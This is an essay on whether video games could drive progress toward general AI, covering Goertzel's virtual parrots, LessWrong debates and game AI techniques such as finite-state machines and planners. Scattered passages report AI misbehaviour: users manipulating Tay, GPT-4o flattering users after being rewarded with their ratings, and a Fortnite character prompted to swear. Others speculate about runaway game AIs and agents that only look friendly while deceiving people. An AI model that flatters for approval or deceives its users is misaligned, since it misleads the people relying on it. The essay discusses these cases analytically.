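Microsoft tried something similar in March 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users soon had it posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, said a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that let users tell Tay exactly what to repeat, which is much cruder than learning.

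Coordination is a serious problem for Goertzel's reply. Mistakes cancel out in a large crowd when people make them independently, because one user's nonsense differs from another's. But a group that repeats the same slogan teaches it consistently, perhaps more consistently than the well-meaning users teach anything. With a single store of knowledge, the slogan could then spread from a few parrots to all of them.

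Tay is weaker evidence against Goertzel's point about communication. Its messages were vile, but people could understand them, and pranksters had no reason to make them unintelligible. Tay also ran for only a day, which was too short for a much larger crowd to correct the damage. Lee pointed out that Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce already had about 40 million users, so a conversational program could be open to a large public without failing as Tay did. But a company that sells a children's pet can't wait for other players to correct the obscenities. It has to filter or check the lessons before they reach the shared store, which means paying staff to supervise players who teach for free.

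### How language models learned instead

Language models learned to talk mainly from text that people had already written for other purposes. During this stage of training, the model receives part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. If the passage is "the red ball is next to the tree", the model might give "tree" a probability *p* of 0.02 after "next to the". Training measures the error as −log *p*, which is large when *p* is small, and adjusts the model to make "tree" more likely there. It does this for every token in the text.

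A parrot that learns from rewards gets much less information. It has to produce a whole sentence before the user reacts, and it can learn from a puzzled reaction that the sentence failed, but not which words would have worked. If the user only approves or disapproves, the reaction carries at most one bit. Identifying the correct token out of 50,000 can carry almost 16 bits, although the real figure is usually lower because language is partly predictable. The parrot also has to find good sentences before anyone can reward them. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10<sup>15</sup> five-word sequences, and nearly all of them are nonsense.

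Goertzel's parrots would not have started from random words, and they could have learned from both what users typed and how they reacted. The PetBrain already reused the structure of sentences it had heard. This makes the proposal more plausible, and as many users as he imagined could have supplied a lot of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on about 300 billion tokens, or very roughly 225 billion words. A million owners who each typed 1,000 words a day to their parrots would have produced that much in about seven and a half months.

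But those owners would mostly have talked to their parrots about whatever was nearby. Existing text covers a wider range of subjects, since it also includes textbooks, novels and arguments about tax law. Novamente would also have had to attract a million daily users with parrots that could barely talk, while OpenAI could collect its text before it had anything to sell.

Human feedback came later. In 2022, OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used those predictions as rewards. Feedback worked well at this stage because GPT-3 could already write sensible sentences, so people only had to choose between them. The training of Novamente's dog had followed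 a similar order, with a demonstration to narrow the search and then praise.

Goertzel was therefore right that an AI could learn language from an enormous number of people who were not paid to teach it. Most of them taught it unknowingly, by writing text that ended up in its training data. He was also right that one shared store of knowledge could serve millions of conversations, and that human reactions could improve the AI.

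Users' reactions have turned out to be a risky reward, even for a model that already speaks well. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it had become too flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and thought they had probably made the problem worse. A virtual parrot rewarded with its owner's approval would have had the same incentive to flatter.

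Goertzel had thought a body important, but language models learned to talk without one. GPT-3 had even less contact with the world than Novamente's dog, which also counts against Grand's objection, at least for language. Text conveyed a great deal of human knowledge, despite being a narrow channel. Goertzel (2020) replied that GPT-3 did not understand the language it generated, and three years later, in the Hyperon paper, he and his colleagues still expected human-level AI to need a more complex design than a language model. That dispute is about how far learning from text can go. His proposal for the games market had depended on the parrots learning to talk first, but language models did so without pet owners to teach them.

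## What did forecasters on LessWrong say for and against?

While Goertzel was still hoping for a partner in the games business, a user of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, gave an 85% chance that the games industry would become a major source of funding for general AI research projects within 20 years. The user defined "major" as enough money to have good odds of causing real progress, and counted joint ventures if the game company put in a nontrivial share. The user later specified video games, because another participant had thought the forecast meant that researchers would raise money by beating casinos.

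This forecast is a version of claim (b), that the games business pays for the research, and it requires the research to make progress but not necessarily to succeed. The forecast runs until about 2030, but so far technology companies and their investors have supplied far more of the money than game studios.

### How to read the votes

The forecast appeared in *The Irrationality Game*, a thread that the user Will Newsome started in October 2010. Participants posted beliefs that they thought other users would reject, each with a probability. Voters upvoted a belief if they disagreed with it and downvoted it if they agreed, so a high score meant that the forum found the belief irrational. Votes on replies worked in the normal way. A comment claiming with 95% confidence that flying saucers are real ranked so high among the site's top comments that another user asked for an explanatory note, in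 case newcomers got the wrong idea.

An upvote meant that the voter thought the games forecast's stated probability was too high or too low, not necessarily that the forecast was false. Two participants voted in opposite ways, but both took the idea seriously. One upvoted the forecast as overconfident but would have downvoted it if the stated probability had been 40%. The other downvoted it to show agreement, but did not expect games to be a bigger source of money than the other major sources.

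The 85% figure is weak evidence by itself. The user gave no calculation, and forecasters earn trust when the events they call 85% likely happen about 85% of the time over many forecasts. Elsewhere in the thread, one participant argued that such numbers are only a figure of speech when they are based on common sense. Others replied that giving a number at least makes people reveal more of what they believe. The thread also invited unpopular opinions, so it is a poor guide to what most LessWrong users expected. The reasons people gave for and against the forecast are more useful.

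### Plots that nobody wrote

One participant thought that graphics were approaching diminishing returns, which could leave room for a studio to try something very different. Laird and van Lent had hoped for the same thing ten years earlier. A commenter on the technology site Slashdot also wrote in 2004 that graphics had more or less peaked, but expected developers to put much of their effort into simulating physics. So even if graphics do level off, a studio could spend its spare money on simulating collapsing buildings rather than on smarter characters. The same commenter thought that the best-selling games probably had bad AI.

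The LessWrong participant's best argument was that the "killer app" would be characters who respond meaningfully when the player talks to them, and who turn the player's ideas into new plot as good as anything the writers had prepared. For example, the player might persuade character A to dress up as character B and fool character C, who is expecting to meet B, even though the developer had not planned for this trick.

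To make it work, the game has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. A needs a reason to agree and has to improvise when C mentions last week's dinner with B. C needs good reasons to believe the disguise or see through it. If the real B then walks in, all three need to react sensibly. Writers could prepare this scene for three particular characters, but a village of 20 allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign the three parts, and this is only one trick. The participant added that the player should not feel that the story has become an exercise in hacking AI code. A character must therefore be fooled only in ways a person could be, and not by a phrase that exploits the code.

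This is better evidence of a demand for broad ability than anything about enemies who shoot well. The demand covers language, social reasoning and a good deal of common sense, but it does not obviously extend to general AI, because the studio still decides what exists in the village. On his website, the games researcher Pieter Spronck says he believes that before 2030 researchers can create characters indistinguishable from human-controlled ones in the "limited and controlled environments" of virtual worlds, but he does not expect AI to rival people in all aspects of intelligence during his lifetime. If such characters are possible without general AI, studios could give players the disguise plot and stop before reaching general AI.

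### Are simple opponents good enough?

Several participants doubted that game opponents needed to be much smarter. The one who proposed the disguise plot thought simple AI already produced reasonably good opponents. Another vaguely remembered reading that the main difficulty was making opponents stupid enough for players to beat.

Someone else replied that this was untrue of games like *Civilization*, in which players build an empire over thousands of years, and especially untrue when players install mods. These are changes to a game, often made by other players, and they can add new features. A computer opponent programmed with instructions for when to build roads has no instructions for a feature that somebody invents a year later. They suggested an engine that would find good strategies by playing many games against itself, and would run again after each change of rules.

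The model for this engine was Eurisko, a program the AI researcher Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. It designed fleets for a tournament of the space-war game *Traveller* by testing them in simulated battles. Lenat won with its fleet in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a new fleet. But Lenat guided the search himself, and he gave Eurisko only about 40% of the credit for the win. The example shows that a program can help find new strategies when the rules change, at least with an AI researcher supervising it.

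An opponent that could relearn would be less narrow, but it would still fall short of a human player, who can read about a new feature and use it sensibly in the first game. In *Stages*, a LessWrong wiki note, alexei (2017) proposed measuring progress toward general AI by the number of games that one AI can play, without counting games that each have their own narrow AI. An engine that has to relearn the game for every mod would not score well. The note also left open whether an AI that could play every game would be a general AI.

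Strategy games are a good test of demand for smarter game characters, since their players spend hundreds of hours with the computer opponent and complain about it at length. The game blogger Tobold (2016) wrote that the opponents in the *Total War* series had become no better at playing it after 15 years of development, and that advertisements often mentioned graphics but almost never AI. He thought studios were increasingly relying on other players to provide intelligent opponents, because matching people against each other seemed far cheaper than creating even a half-decent AI. This is one blogger's impression, and he cited no development budgets. But the series kept selling for 15 years with the same weak opponents, which suggests that buyers care less about better ones than their complaints imply.

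### The half-finished character

The participant who liked the disguise plot also saw two obstacles to selling it; one was that the games industry had been very conservative about unusual AI techniques. More recently, in NYU Tandon's *Why the Game Industry Is Insulated from a Potential AI Crash*, Togelius estimates that even if AI development stopped today, the industry would need at least ten years to work out how best to integrate existing AI. A slow industry can still buy smart characters once somebody else has built them, but it is unlikely to produce general AI first.

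Conservatism might give one bold studio an opening, but that studio would still face the other obstacle. Half-finished graphics can be impressive, the participant wrote, but a half-finished general character "will probably look quite weird and stupid in a game plot". A lake with crude reflections still looks better than a flat blue sheet, and its faults don't harm the rest of the game. But if C greets the disguised A by the wrong name, the scheme fails, and the player can't tell whether C saw through the disguise or the program mixed up the characters.

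A simple calculation shows how slowly such a character becomes presentable. Suppose that a player makes 50 remarks to it, and that each answer has the same independent chance of being sensible:

| Chance that an answer is sensible | Players who meet no blunder in 50 remarks |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A studio may need years of good work to get from 90% to 95% reliability. That halves the number of blunders, but 92% of its players will still run into at least one. Most of the commercial benefit comes from later improvements, and until then the character has to compete with a menu of prepared answers that never goes wrong.

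This challenges the third of the five conditions, that every intermediate step pays for itself. Better graphics could earn money from the start, so the industry could improve them for decades without anyone having to believe in the final result. A general character, however, may earn less than a scripted one for several sequels before it earns more.

The developer Remco Straatman gives some support for this in GameSpot's *The Future of AI in Games*. He thought the player's computer-controlled companions needed more improvement than any other part of game AI. Companions should stay close but keep out of the line of fire, and follow the player without fidgeting. Players also see them much closer up than they see enemies, so errors are easier to spot. Straatman was talking about where characters stand, and conversation gives them many more ways to go wrong.

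A studio can reduce the problem by using the new character where mistakes do little harm. A talking parrot may be funnier when it talks nonsense, and a drunk in a tavern can say almost anything if the plot never depends on him. Players can also be forgiving, which the calculation leaves out. But a studio that keeps its smartest character out of the plot loses the disguise scene, which was the reason to want such a character. Investors might instead fund AI through the awkward years, as they did with language models, but then players' demand would not have paid for the progress. Language models still have this problem. When Epic Games put a talking Darth Vader into *Fortnite* in 2025, players soon got him to swear.

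### By accident or on purpose

A later LessWrong thread asked how general AI might plausibly come into existence if no smart people were working specifically on AI safety. The user who started it listed eight possibilities:

1. an improved version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant
2. a program that writes advertisements for people to click on
3. a similar program for spam
4. a program that trades on the stock market
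5. a program that makes viral music videos from scratch
6. an artificial programmer
7. a program that searches data for threats to national security
8. uploads, or computer copies of human brains

The user's list includes entertainment (the music videos) but not game bots. That omission proves little, since the user only wrote down what came to mind. The replies matter more because they apply to any product that is supposed to become generally intelligent while its makers are trying to sell something else.

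One participant replied that anyone who knew enough to make the first seven generally intelligent "by mistake" would know enough to do it intentionally, so general AI would most likely come from somebody trying to create it. If this is right, the fifth condition fails, because a deliberate project will reach general AI before the shopkeeper in the last sequel does.

The user who had made the list asked where that knowledge would come from, and whether someone wouldn't have used it to make a lot of money before it was clearly sufficient for general AI. This is close to the case for the incremental path. In principle, game studios could do most of the work for profit, until a company with other ambitions noticed how clever game characters had become and finished the job. General AI would then have come mostly from games, even though that company built it on purpose.

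The word "enough" is also a problem, because people can have a method that would produce general AI without knowing that it would. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, and found that it could also translate and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its prompt. A game studio might likewise train a shopkeeper character on millions of conversations and discover that it can help with a tax return. Before that discovery, a rival that wanted general AI would not have known to copy the studio's method.

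Some writers expected generality to come from combining many narrow systems. Brian Tomasik found this plausible in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, after cognitive science had persuaded him that brains also combine parts that look dumb up close. A contributor to Edge, a website of essays by scientists and other thinkers, expected researchers to cobble AI components together, but added that they would also need much more efficient systems for learning and forming concepts than existed at the time. A game studio with a hundred modules in its shopkeeper has the components, but it has little commercial reason to spend years inventing those learning systems, whereas someone aiming at general AI has an obvious reason.

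The two participants then argued about who that someone would be. The one who expected a deliberate project thought researchers would do the great majority of the work for the usual reasons people do research, perhaps with a government arms race near the end. The other replied that the people trying to build general AI at the time seemed like "kooks" with little support from respectable people. In a similar exchange about Google in *The Irrationality Game*, a participant doubted that the company was working on general AI yet, because it was doing well with statistical methods and clever tricks, while general AI would take a lot of work for a very uncertain benefit.

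That was a sensible reading of a company's incentives, and it ought to apply even more strongly to a game studio, which has less money and a release date to meet. But Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI started the following year, and both laboratories had said they wanted to build general AI. Companies were willing to fund that goal directly, despite the uncertain benefit, rather than wait for general AI to develop from an advertising program or a shopkeeper in a game. The prediction that general AI would be a deliberate project has therefore held up well, although neither participant had expected companies to take the lead.

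### Interesting stories and true ones

Another participant in the later thread compared how much incentive each product on the list gives developers to make AI more general. A program that makes viral videos about nanotechnology needs to tell a short, interesting story, which is mostly a matter of human psychology. An investment program has to judge whether a company's nanotechnology is realistic or nice-sounding nonsense. Because the stock market contains many kinds of companies, developers of investment programs have the greatest incentive to make them general. The participant added that this incentive doesn't mean the problem has been solved.

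The argument is fair to music videos but a little unfair to games. Players, unlike viewers of a video, can question a shopkeeper, and the disguise plot fails if the characters contradict the facts of their own world. An interactive story therefore has to be consistent, but the studio chooses the facts it must be consistent with. If a player asks the village blacksmith how he hardens steel, he can give a plausible wrong answer or say it is a guild secret, and the game may be just as enjoyable, whereas an investor who accepts a plausible wrong answer loses money.

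Investing is also less demanding than the argument implies. A trading program can profit from patterns in prices without any information about what the companies make, much as the *Warcraft* opponent could provide a battle without running an economy. Finance did eventually contribute to general-purpose AI in one conspicuous case. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that traded by computer and paid for DeepSeek's early work. But DeepSeek set out to build language models, so even in finance, which had the better incentive, general AI did not develop gradually from the trading programs themselves.

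### What a successful game AI might do

Several participants worried about the games route working, and warned that it would be very bad if a computer opponent went "FOOM", the forum's slang for an AI that improves itself so fast that nobody can control it. One replied that such an opponent would be trying to give people a good game, not to crush them. This is true of most game AI, but it is only partly reassuring because, as another participant pointed out, an AI might pursue a particular kind of fun, such as rescue scenarios, which require somebody to be in danger.

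The participant who had defended the opponent's good intentions thought the bigger risk was a game that gets people to play more than is good for them. Someone replied that this would be one of the better possible futures.

Two years after the thread, a LessWrong user called iceman wrote a novel about that future, *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012). In it, a game company builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online *My Little Pony* game. CelestAI is instructed to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", and it persuades them to have their minds copied into the game for good. Ten years later, iceman commented on gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, arguing that its AI, Clippy, was significantly less likely to come into existence than CelestAI. This is about as directly as anyone on the forum said that a dangerous general AI could come out of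 a game, though iceman's own novel is not evidence that one will.

A participant in *The Irrationality Game* offered a hopeful version, noting that games already push players to learn more, think faster, cooperate and act like the people they wish they were. These improvements resemble those in coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI should do what people would want if they had improved in such ways. Researchers might therefore build a friendly general AI as a deliberate project and use a game to fund it, though the participant admitted it could be a hard pitch.

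In the later thread, one participant thought that an AI descended from Siri would probably be friendly because the market selects friendly agents. The user gjm replied that it selects "friendly-looking agents", citing cars sold with known dangerous defects and wine containing poisonous chemicals that taste nice. The first participant objected that companies made the harmful decisions in these cases, and that the software was not complex enough to deceive anyone. The participant added that customers want an agent on their side, so they would prefer one that nobody had rigged, and that governments could regulate the rest.

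The objection is reasonable for the Siri of that time, but a general AI would be complex enough to deceive people. Customers can also choose the honest agent only if they can tell which one it is. This is especially hard for players, because game characters are meant to perform convincingly. A tavern keeper who acts delighted to see the player and sorry to see them go may be good company, or may be there to keep a paying customer playing late into the night. While playing, the player would like both versions equally well.

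## Why did characters in commercial games stay simple?

The tavern keepers in commercial games were far too simple to deceive anyone. In *Three States and a Plan*, Orkin (2006), who designed the AI for the shooter *F.E.A.R.*, told other developers that nearly every game with any AI used some form of finite-state machine to control its characters. The machine decided what a character did, and a search method called A* (pronounced "A star") found the character's path across the map.

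### A guard with three states

A finite-state machine is a list of things a character can be doing, called states, plus rules for switching between them. The character is always in exactly one state. A castle guard might have three:

| State | What the guard does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Walks a fixed route | Sees the player: switch to Chase |
| Chase | Runs at the player and attacks | Loses sight of the player: switch to Search |
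| Search | Looks around where the player disappeared | Sees the player: switch to Chase. Finds nobody for 20 seconds: switch to Patrol |

A player sees a guard notice an intruder, search and eventually give up. The program needs only three states and four rules for switching between them to produce this behavior. It has no memory, so the guard will go back to walking past a murdered colleague's body. A programmer can fix that by adding an Alarmed state, but then has to decide how it connects to the other three.

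The number of possible switches between states grows faster than the number of states. A machine with *n* states has *n*(*n* − 1) possible switches, which is 6 for the three-state guard but 380 for a character with 20 states. Most need no rule, but somebody has to work out which ones do. Grand Text Auto (2008) noted that a studio could write one big machine for a character's whole behaviour, but managing it would be a huge challenge and any change might have unexpected results.

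Orkin had tried dividing the machine up in *No One Lives Forever 2*, a spy game from 2002. Each character had several goals that competed for control, and each goal had its own small machine. Differences between characters complicated these machines. Some policemen were out of shape and had to stop for breath during a chase, so the chase machine needed an extra branch that no other character used. The machines also shared no information. Only the Work goal tracked whether a character was sitting at a desk, so if the player shot an office worker there, the victim would finish working, stand up, push in the chair and then fall down dead.

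Late in development, the team decided that characters should turn on the light when they entered a dark room, so it had to revisit the machine inside every goal. Orkin wrote that over two years the machines became so bloated that they threatened the project's stability.

### The planner in *F.E.A.R.*

Orkin's studio, Monolith, had one AI programmer and many characters. For *F.E.A.R.* (2005), he wanted the characters to take over some of the work by choosing their own sequences of actions. The game still had a state machine, but with only three states, two of which were nearly the same, so a character was either going somewhere or playing an animation. A planner did the hard part, which was deciding where to go and which animation to play.

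The planner was based on STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971, according to IEEE Spectrum. It describes the world with variables, such as whether a weapon is loaded. A goal is a value that one of these variables should have. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the character can perform it, and effects, which become true afterwards. Orkin also gave each action a weight, so that characters would prefer some plans to others.

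Suppose a soldier's goal is to kill the player, who is in the next room and visible through a window. The soldier's weapon is empty, but he has spare ammunition. He has five actions, with costs made up for this example:

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | Weapon is loaded | Player is dead | 2 |
| Reload | Soldier has spare ammunition | Weapon is loaded | 2 |
| Punch | Soldier is next to the player | Player is dead | 1 |
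| Run through the door | Door opens | Soldier is next to the player | 5 |
| Dive through the window | Window is within reach | Soldier is next to the player | 8 |

The planner can work backwards from the goal:

1. Two actions would kill the player, so the planner starts one partial plan with Punch, at a cost of 1, and another with Shoot, at a cost of 2.
2. It extends the cheapest partial plan first. The soldier has to be next to the player to punch, and can get there by the door or the window. The two complete plans cost 6 and 9.
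3. Shoot, at 2, is still cheaper than either, so the planner extends it as well. Shooting requires a loaded weapon, and the soldier can reload. This plan costs 4.
4. Nothing left on the list costs less than 4, so the soldier reloads and shoots.

A* normally adds an estimate of the remaining cost to avoid extending unpromising plans, but a search this small doesn't need one.

If the soldier has no ammunition, the same search produces a plan to run through the door and punch. If the player then holds the door shut, the soldier tries it, fails, records that it is blocked and plans again. The search now picks diving through the window, without anyone having to write a rule that leads from blocked doors to windows. Orkin described nearly the same behaviour in the real game, though his soldier also tried kicking the door.

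The planner also made it easier to create different characters. Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy, but different actions. The soldier walked around until he saw the player, then opened fire. The assassin clung to a wall, then jumped down and attacked with his fists. The rat couldn't attack, so it only patrolled. When Monolith decided late in development to add flying drones, it combined the ghosts' flying actions with the soldiers' shooting.

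But the studio's staff still had to supply everything the planner arranged. They chose the variables, set the priority of each goal, and wrote every action with its preconditions, effects and animation. They marked places on the maps where characters could take cover or lie in ambush. A soldier could not plan to block a door with a bookcase unless someone had written an action for pushing bookcases. Each plan could also involve only one weapon and one target, because the description of the world had one slot for each.

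Unlike the search method, this knowledge would not work in every game. A studio making a farming game would have to replace "reload" and "take cover" with actions for milking cows and mending fences. Another shooter could reuse some of the actions, but only because its world would be nearly the same. The planner therefore made each extra character in *F.E.A.R.* less work to add, but it didn't make any of them much better at coping with an unfamiliar world.

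### Teamwork that wasn't there

*F.E.A.R.* won GameSpot's award for best artificial intelligence, and players admired how the soldiers worked together, though much of that teamwork did not exist. The squads had four simple routines, such as one soldier firing while the others moved to cover. Orkin admitted that the game had no complex squad behaviours such as flanking. If the nearest free cover was on the other side of a wall, a soldier heading for it might come round the side of the player, who would assume that the squad had planned it.

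Dialogue made the soldiers seem smarter than they were. The program chose their lines after it had decided what everyone would do. The last surviving soldier in a squad would say that he needed reinforcements. The program had no way to send any, but the player would soon meet more soldiers anyway and assume they were the reinforcements. A soldier under fire with nowhere better to hide would shout that he had nowhere to go, which made standing still look less stupid. One player wrote online that the soldiers seemed to understand each other's orders.

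Many players also said that the soldiers reminded them of the marines in *Half-Life*, a shooter from 1998. They presumably meant this as a compliment, but Orkin wrote, "It seems that we haven't made much progress in seven years," and he thought it was worse that people seemed happy about it. His planner was a technical advance, but much of its benefit went to the studio, which could add behaviours more easily. If players are content with enemies as smart as those marines, demand for smarter ones may run out long before they reach human-level ability.

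### Two games with characters that learned

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* never became more cunning, no matter how long someone played. IEEE Spectrum found only a few commercial games whose characters learned, including *Creatures* and *Black & White*.

A developer of *Creatures* told *Game Developer* that conventional AI usually ends up as a massive store of knowledge that can handle only the problems it was programmed for. *Creatures* instead gave each of its virtual pets a neural network with about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996). Sixteen of the neurons stood for actions, such as "walk west" or "activate it", where "it" was whatever had the creature's attention. The creature performed the action whose neuron fired most strongly.

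The creatures learned which action suited which situation through signals from a simulated body chemistry. Each creature had drives, such as hunger, and a chemical represented the strength of each. Satisfying a drive produced a reward chemical, which strengthened the connections that had just favoured the action. Making a drive worse produced a punishment chemical, which strengthened connections that discouraged the action. Food earned no reward if the creature was already full, so creatures learned to eat only when they were hungry. The player could also reward a creature by stroking it or punish it with a slap.

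The creatures could apply what they had learned to new situations that shared features with old ones. A creature that had suffered from hitting big green things and kissing things with staring eyes would have reason to be careful with a big green thing with staring eyes. But the creatures did not have to learn to see, because the program activated a neuron when a certain kind of object came into view. They also had to fit everything they learned into the same short list of actions.

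Grand and colleagues called their model of the brain in *Creatures* unambitious. They had seen creatures appear to cooperate over a ball and chase each other out of unrequited love, but could not tell how much of this was genuine and how much the observer had imagined. Before the launch, they wrote that "Sales figures will be our results". By that standard the game did well, selling 600,000 copies by October 1998, according to Times Higher Education.

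In *Black & White* (2001), the player was a god who ruled villagers and trained a giant animal. The animal learned by watching the player and from experience. It might bite a fence, find that it was still hungry, and avoid fences afterwards. It also learned when the player stroked or slapped it after an action.

Wexler (2002), in *Artificial Intelligence in Games*, a student paper that drew on notes by the game's AI programmer Richard Evans, shows how this worked. Suppose the creature has attacked nine towns. The four attacks on friendly towns each earned a score of −1.0, while the five on enemy towns earned between −0.4 and +0.4. The program looks for questions that divide the attacks into groups with similar scores:

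1. It first asks whether the town is friendly, because this puts all the −1.0 scores together. The creature will not attack friendly towns.
2. Among enemy towns, it asks about the defences. The attack on a weakly defended town scored +0.4, while those on strongly defended towns scored −0.2 and −0.4. The creature will attack the weak and leave the strong alone.
3. Attacks on towns with medium defences scored 0.0 and +0.2, so the program also asks which tribe lives there.

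The result is a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a yes or no. This lets the creature learn efficiently from a few slaps, because a single tree covers even towns it has never seen. But the developers had already chosen allegiance, defences and tribe as the subjects of those questions. The creature also could not plan a sequence of actions, as a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* could. According to Wexler, it looked up its current desire in a table to find the right kind of action. A commenter in Slashdot's *Talking 'Bout Game AIs* called the creature easily the best AI in a consumer game, but hardly cutting-edge research.

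Accounts differ on who wrote the creature's AI. Evans probably wrote most of the AI in the finished game, though Hassabis, the future co-founder of DeepMind, may have contributed to an early version. Around the time of release, Computer Graphics World (2001) credited Evans with the game's system of good and evil, and Wexler called him the chief AI developer. Bukowski, in *Black & White Co-Founder Awarded Nobel Prize. Demis Hassabis Accomplished Great Thing*, calls Hassabis the lead AI programmer, and GamesRadar's *Playing God* (2026) says that Hassabis and Evans coded the creature together. But the game took about three years to make, and MobyGames' *Demis Hassabis* says Hassabis left the studio, Lionhead, soon after helping to set it up.

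### Why few studios followed

Poor sales do not explain why learning characters stayed rare. MCV's *Playing God is fun* put sales of the *Black & White* series at 2.5 to 3 million. Players were evidently willing to pay for a pet that learned, and this is some of the best evidence for the first of the five conditions.

Laird and van Lent gave a better explanation in 2005, in a tutorial on machine learning at the Game Developers Conference. According to *Postcard from GDC 2005* (Sánchez-Crespo Dalmau, 2005), they warned that a character that learns is harder to predict and control, and may improve slowly or get stuck. They also discussed when a studio should fake learning instead. This advice was sensible, but much more cautious than their earlier claim that games would soon need human-level AI.

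A tester can check the castle guard by triggering each of its four switches, but nobody can test a creature this way if its behaviour depends on hours of treatment by its owner, because every owner will treat it differently. This matters less in a pet game. Grand and colleagues distinguished between a game, which has a score and an end, and a "software toy", which the user can play with indefinitely. Odd behaviour is part of the fun of a toy, but in a shooter, a soldier who learned from experience to stay in the barracks would ruin the level.

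Limited processor time also helped keep characters simple. At 60 frames a second, a game has about 17 milliseconds to prepare each frame, and drawing the graphics takes much of that. IEEE Spectrum noted that a game with hundreds or thousands of bots often has only a few milliseconds to work out where each one should go. *Creatures* could run about ten of its animals on a typical computer before it slowed down badly. Computer Graphics World reported that Lionhead had designed *Black & White* for PCs with 200 MHz processors.

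Studios had to save computing power as a result. Orkin's soldiers checked for an escape route only when they were considering running away, because keeping that information up to date would have taken too much computing. But processors kept getting faster, and Monolith fit a planner into a game in 2005. A lack of computing power therefore explains why characters were simple in 1996 much better than it explains why they stayed simple.

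### Opponents that are supposed to lose

In many games, a studio has to make the computer play worse than it could. Wexler explains that in early versions of *Pong*, the table tennis game, the program could calculate exactly where the ball would cross the line and send its paddle there. To give the player a chance, the developers made the paddle move too slowly to arrive in time, or sometimes go to the wrong place.

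A computer should always win a game of quick, accurate responses, so the studio reduces its skill to imitate human failings. The book *Trigger Happy* calls this "artificial stupidity". It makes the match more enjoyable for the player without requiring a more intelligent opponent. Laird and Duchi adjusted the Quakebot's skill in the same way, by changing its aim and reaction time.

This explanation works less well for strategy games, where quick reactions are not enough and players complain that the computer plays badly. But studios can let people play each other instead. Winter, a programmer who trained bots for the strategy game *CodeCraft*, notes in *Machine Learning and the Future of Video Games* that many of the world's most popular games do this. They match each player with people of similar skill, who can keep the game challenging for hundreds of hours.

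In a multiplayer game, customers serve as each other's opponents, which is the cheap substitute for AI that Tobold had noticed. They adapt to new tactics, hold grudges and learn new rules without any help from the programmers, though the studio has to pay for servers and deal with cheating.

Human opponents do have limits. When a game has few players, they have to wait for a match or play people who are much better or worse than they are. Very long matches and games that give the two sides very different roles also don't work well with human opponents. Winter thinks better bots would be especially useful in these cases, but a studio whose game has too few players also has less money to spend on research.

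### The cost of a bot that learns to play

By 2019, researchers had trained bots that could beat top human players at two complex strategy games, *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*. Winter cites an estimate that such systems cost tens of millions of dollars in computing. For the same money, a studio could have paid for a great many soldiers controlled by finite-state machines.

The cost also continues after the bot learns to play. Studios keep changing the rules of competitive games to stop one strategy from dominating, and each change can make some of the bot's training useless. Winter saw this on a small scale while redesigning *CodeCraft*. A new long-range missile accidentally expired too soon, and the bots learned to dart into range, fire and retreat faster than the enemy's missiles could follow. Winter fixed the missile, but the bots' play then showed that fast units with long-range weapons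 were far too strong, so the game needed another change and the bots needed more training.

Winter expected the cost to become manageable, because cheaper hardware and more efficient training could cut it by a factor of 1,000 or more within a decade, from tens of millions of dollars to tens of thousands. Most games also don't need a champion-level opponent, and the *Dota 2* bot reached the level of a fairly strong player after only 7% of its training. Winter imagined a studio in 2028 where a server costing $150,000 over three years trains hundreds of opponents, and adapting one to a rule change takes less than an hour.

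The *CodeCraft* experiment partly supports this forecast. Winter could train a bot in less than a day. Redesigning the game took a few days' work and several weeks of computing on a graphics processor. But *CodeCraft* is much simpler than *StarCraft II*, and the bots were most useful for finding flaws in the rules before anyone else played. A studio might therefore buy a very capable bot as a playtester and still give its customers a weaker one.

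Even if Winter is right about the price, a bot that needs another hour of training after every change is still narrow, like the self-playing engine that a LessWrong user suggested for *Civilization*.

### The BotPrize

Some researchers set out to make game characters seem human. UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* describes the BotPrize, a contest in the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004* in which bots played against each other and about the same number of people. Everyone tried to score points by killing opponents, and also carried a "judging gun" for tagging them as human or bot. The prize went to the bot that the human judges rated most human.

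In 2012, two bots shared the $7,000 prize. One was UT^2, by Risto Miikkulainen, Jacob Schrum and Igor Karpov of the University of Texas at Austin, and the other was MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu. Both got a humanness rating of 52%, while the human players averaged 40%.

The judges did worse than chance at recognising people, since tossing a coin would have given the human players a score of about 50%. The bots matched what judges in the middle of a gunfight expected a human player to look like better than many real players did, and they didn't need to match everything human players could do.

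The Texas team evolved neural networks to control UT^2 in combat by testing many networks, keeping the successful ones and making variations of them. When the team selected networks only for killing opponents, they developed perfect aim, which revealed that UT^2 was a bot. The team therefore made the bot less accurate when it moved quickly or shot from far away, and evolved the best fighters it could within those limits.

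The team also modelled some behaviour directly on human players, including how they moved around. Schrum pointed out that people with a grudge will chase one opponent even when they would do better to leave, so UT^2 did the same. This made the bot slightly worse at the game but more convincing as a person. MirrorBot also relied on imitation and could copy the movements of a player in front of it. None of these methods would help a bot play another game, let alone do a job outside games, such as running a shop.

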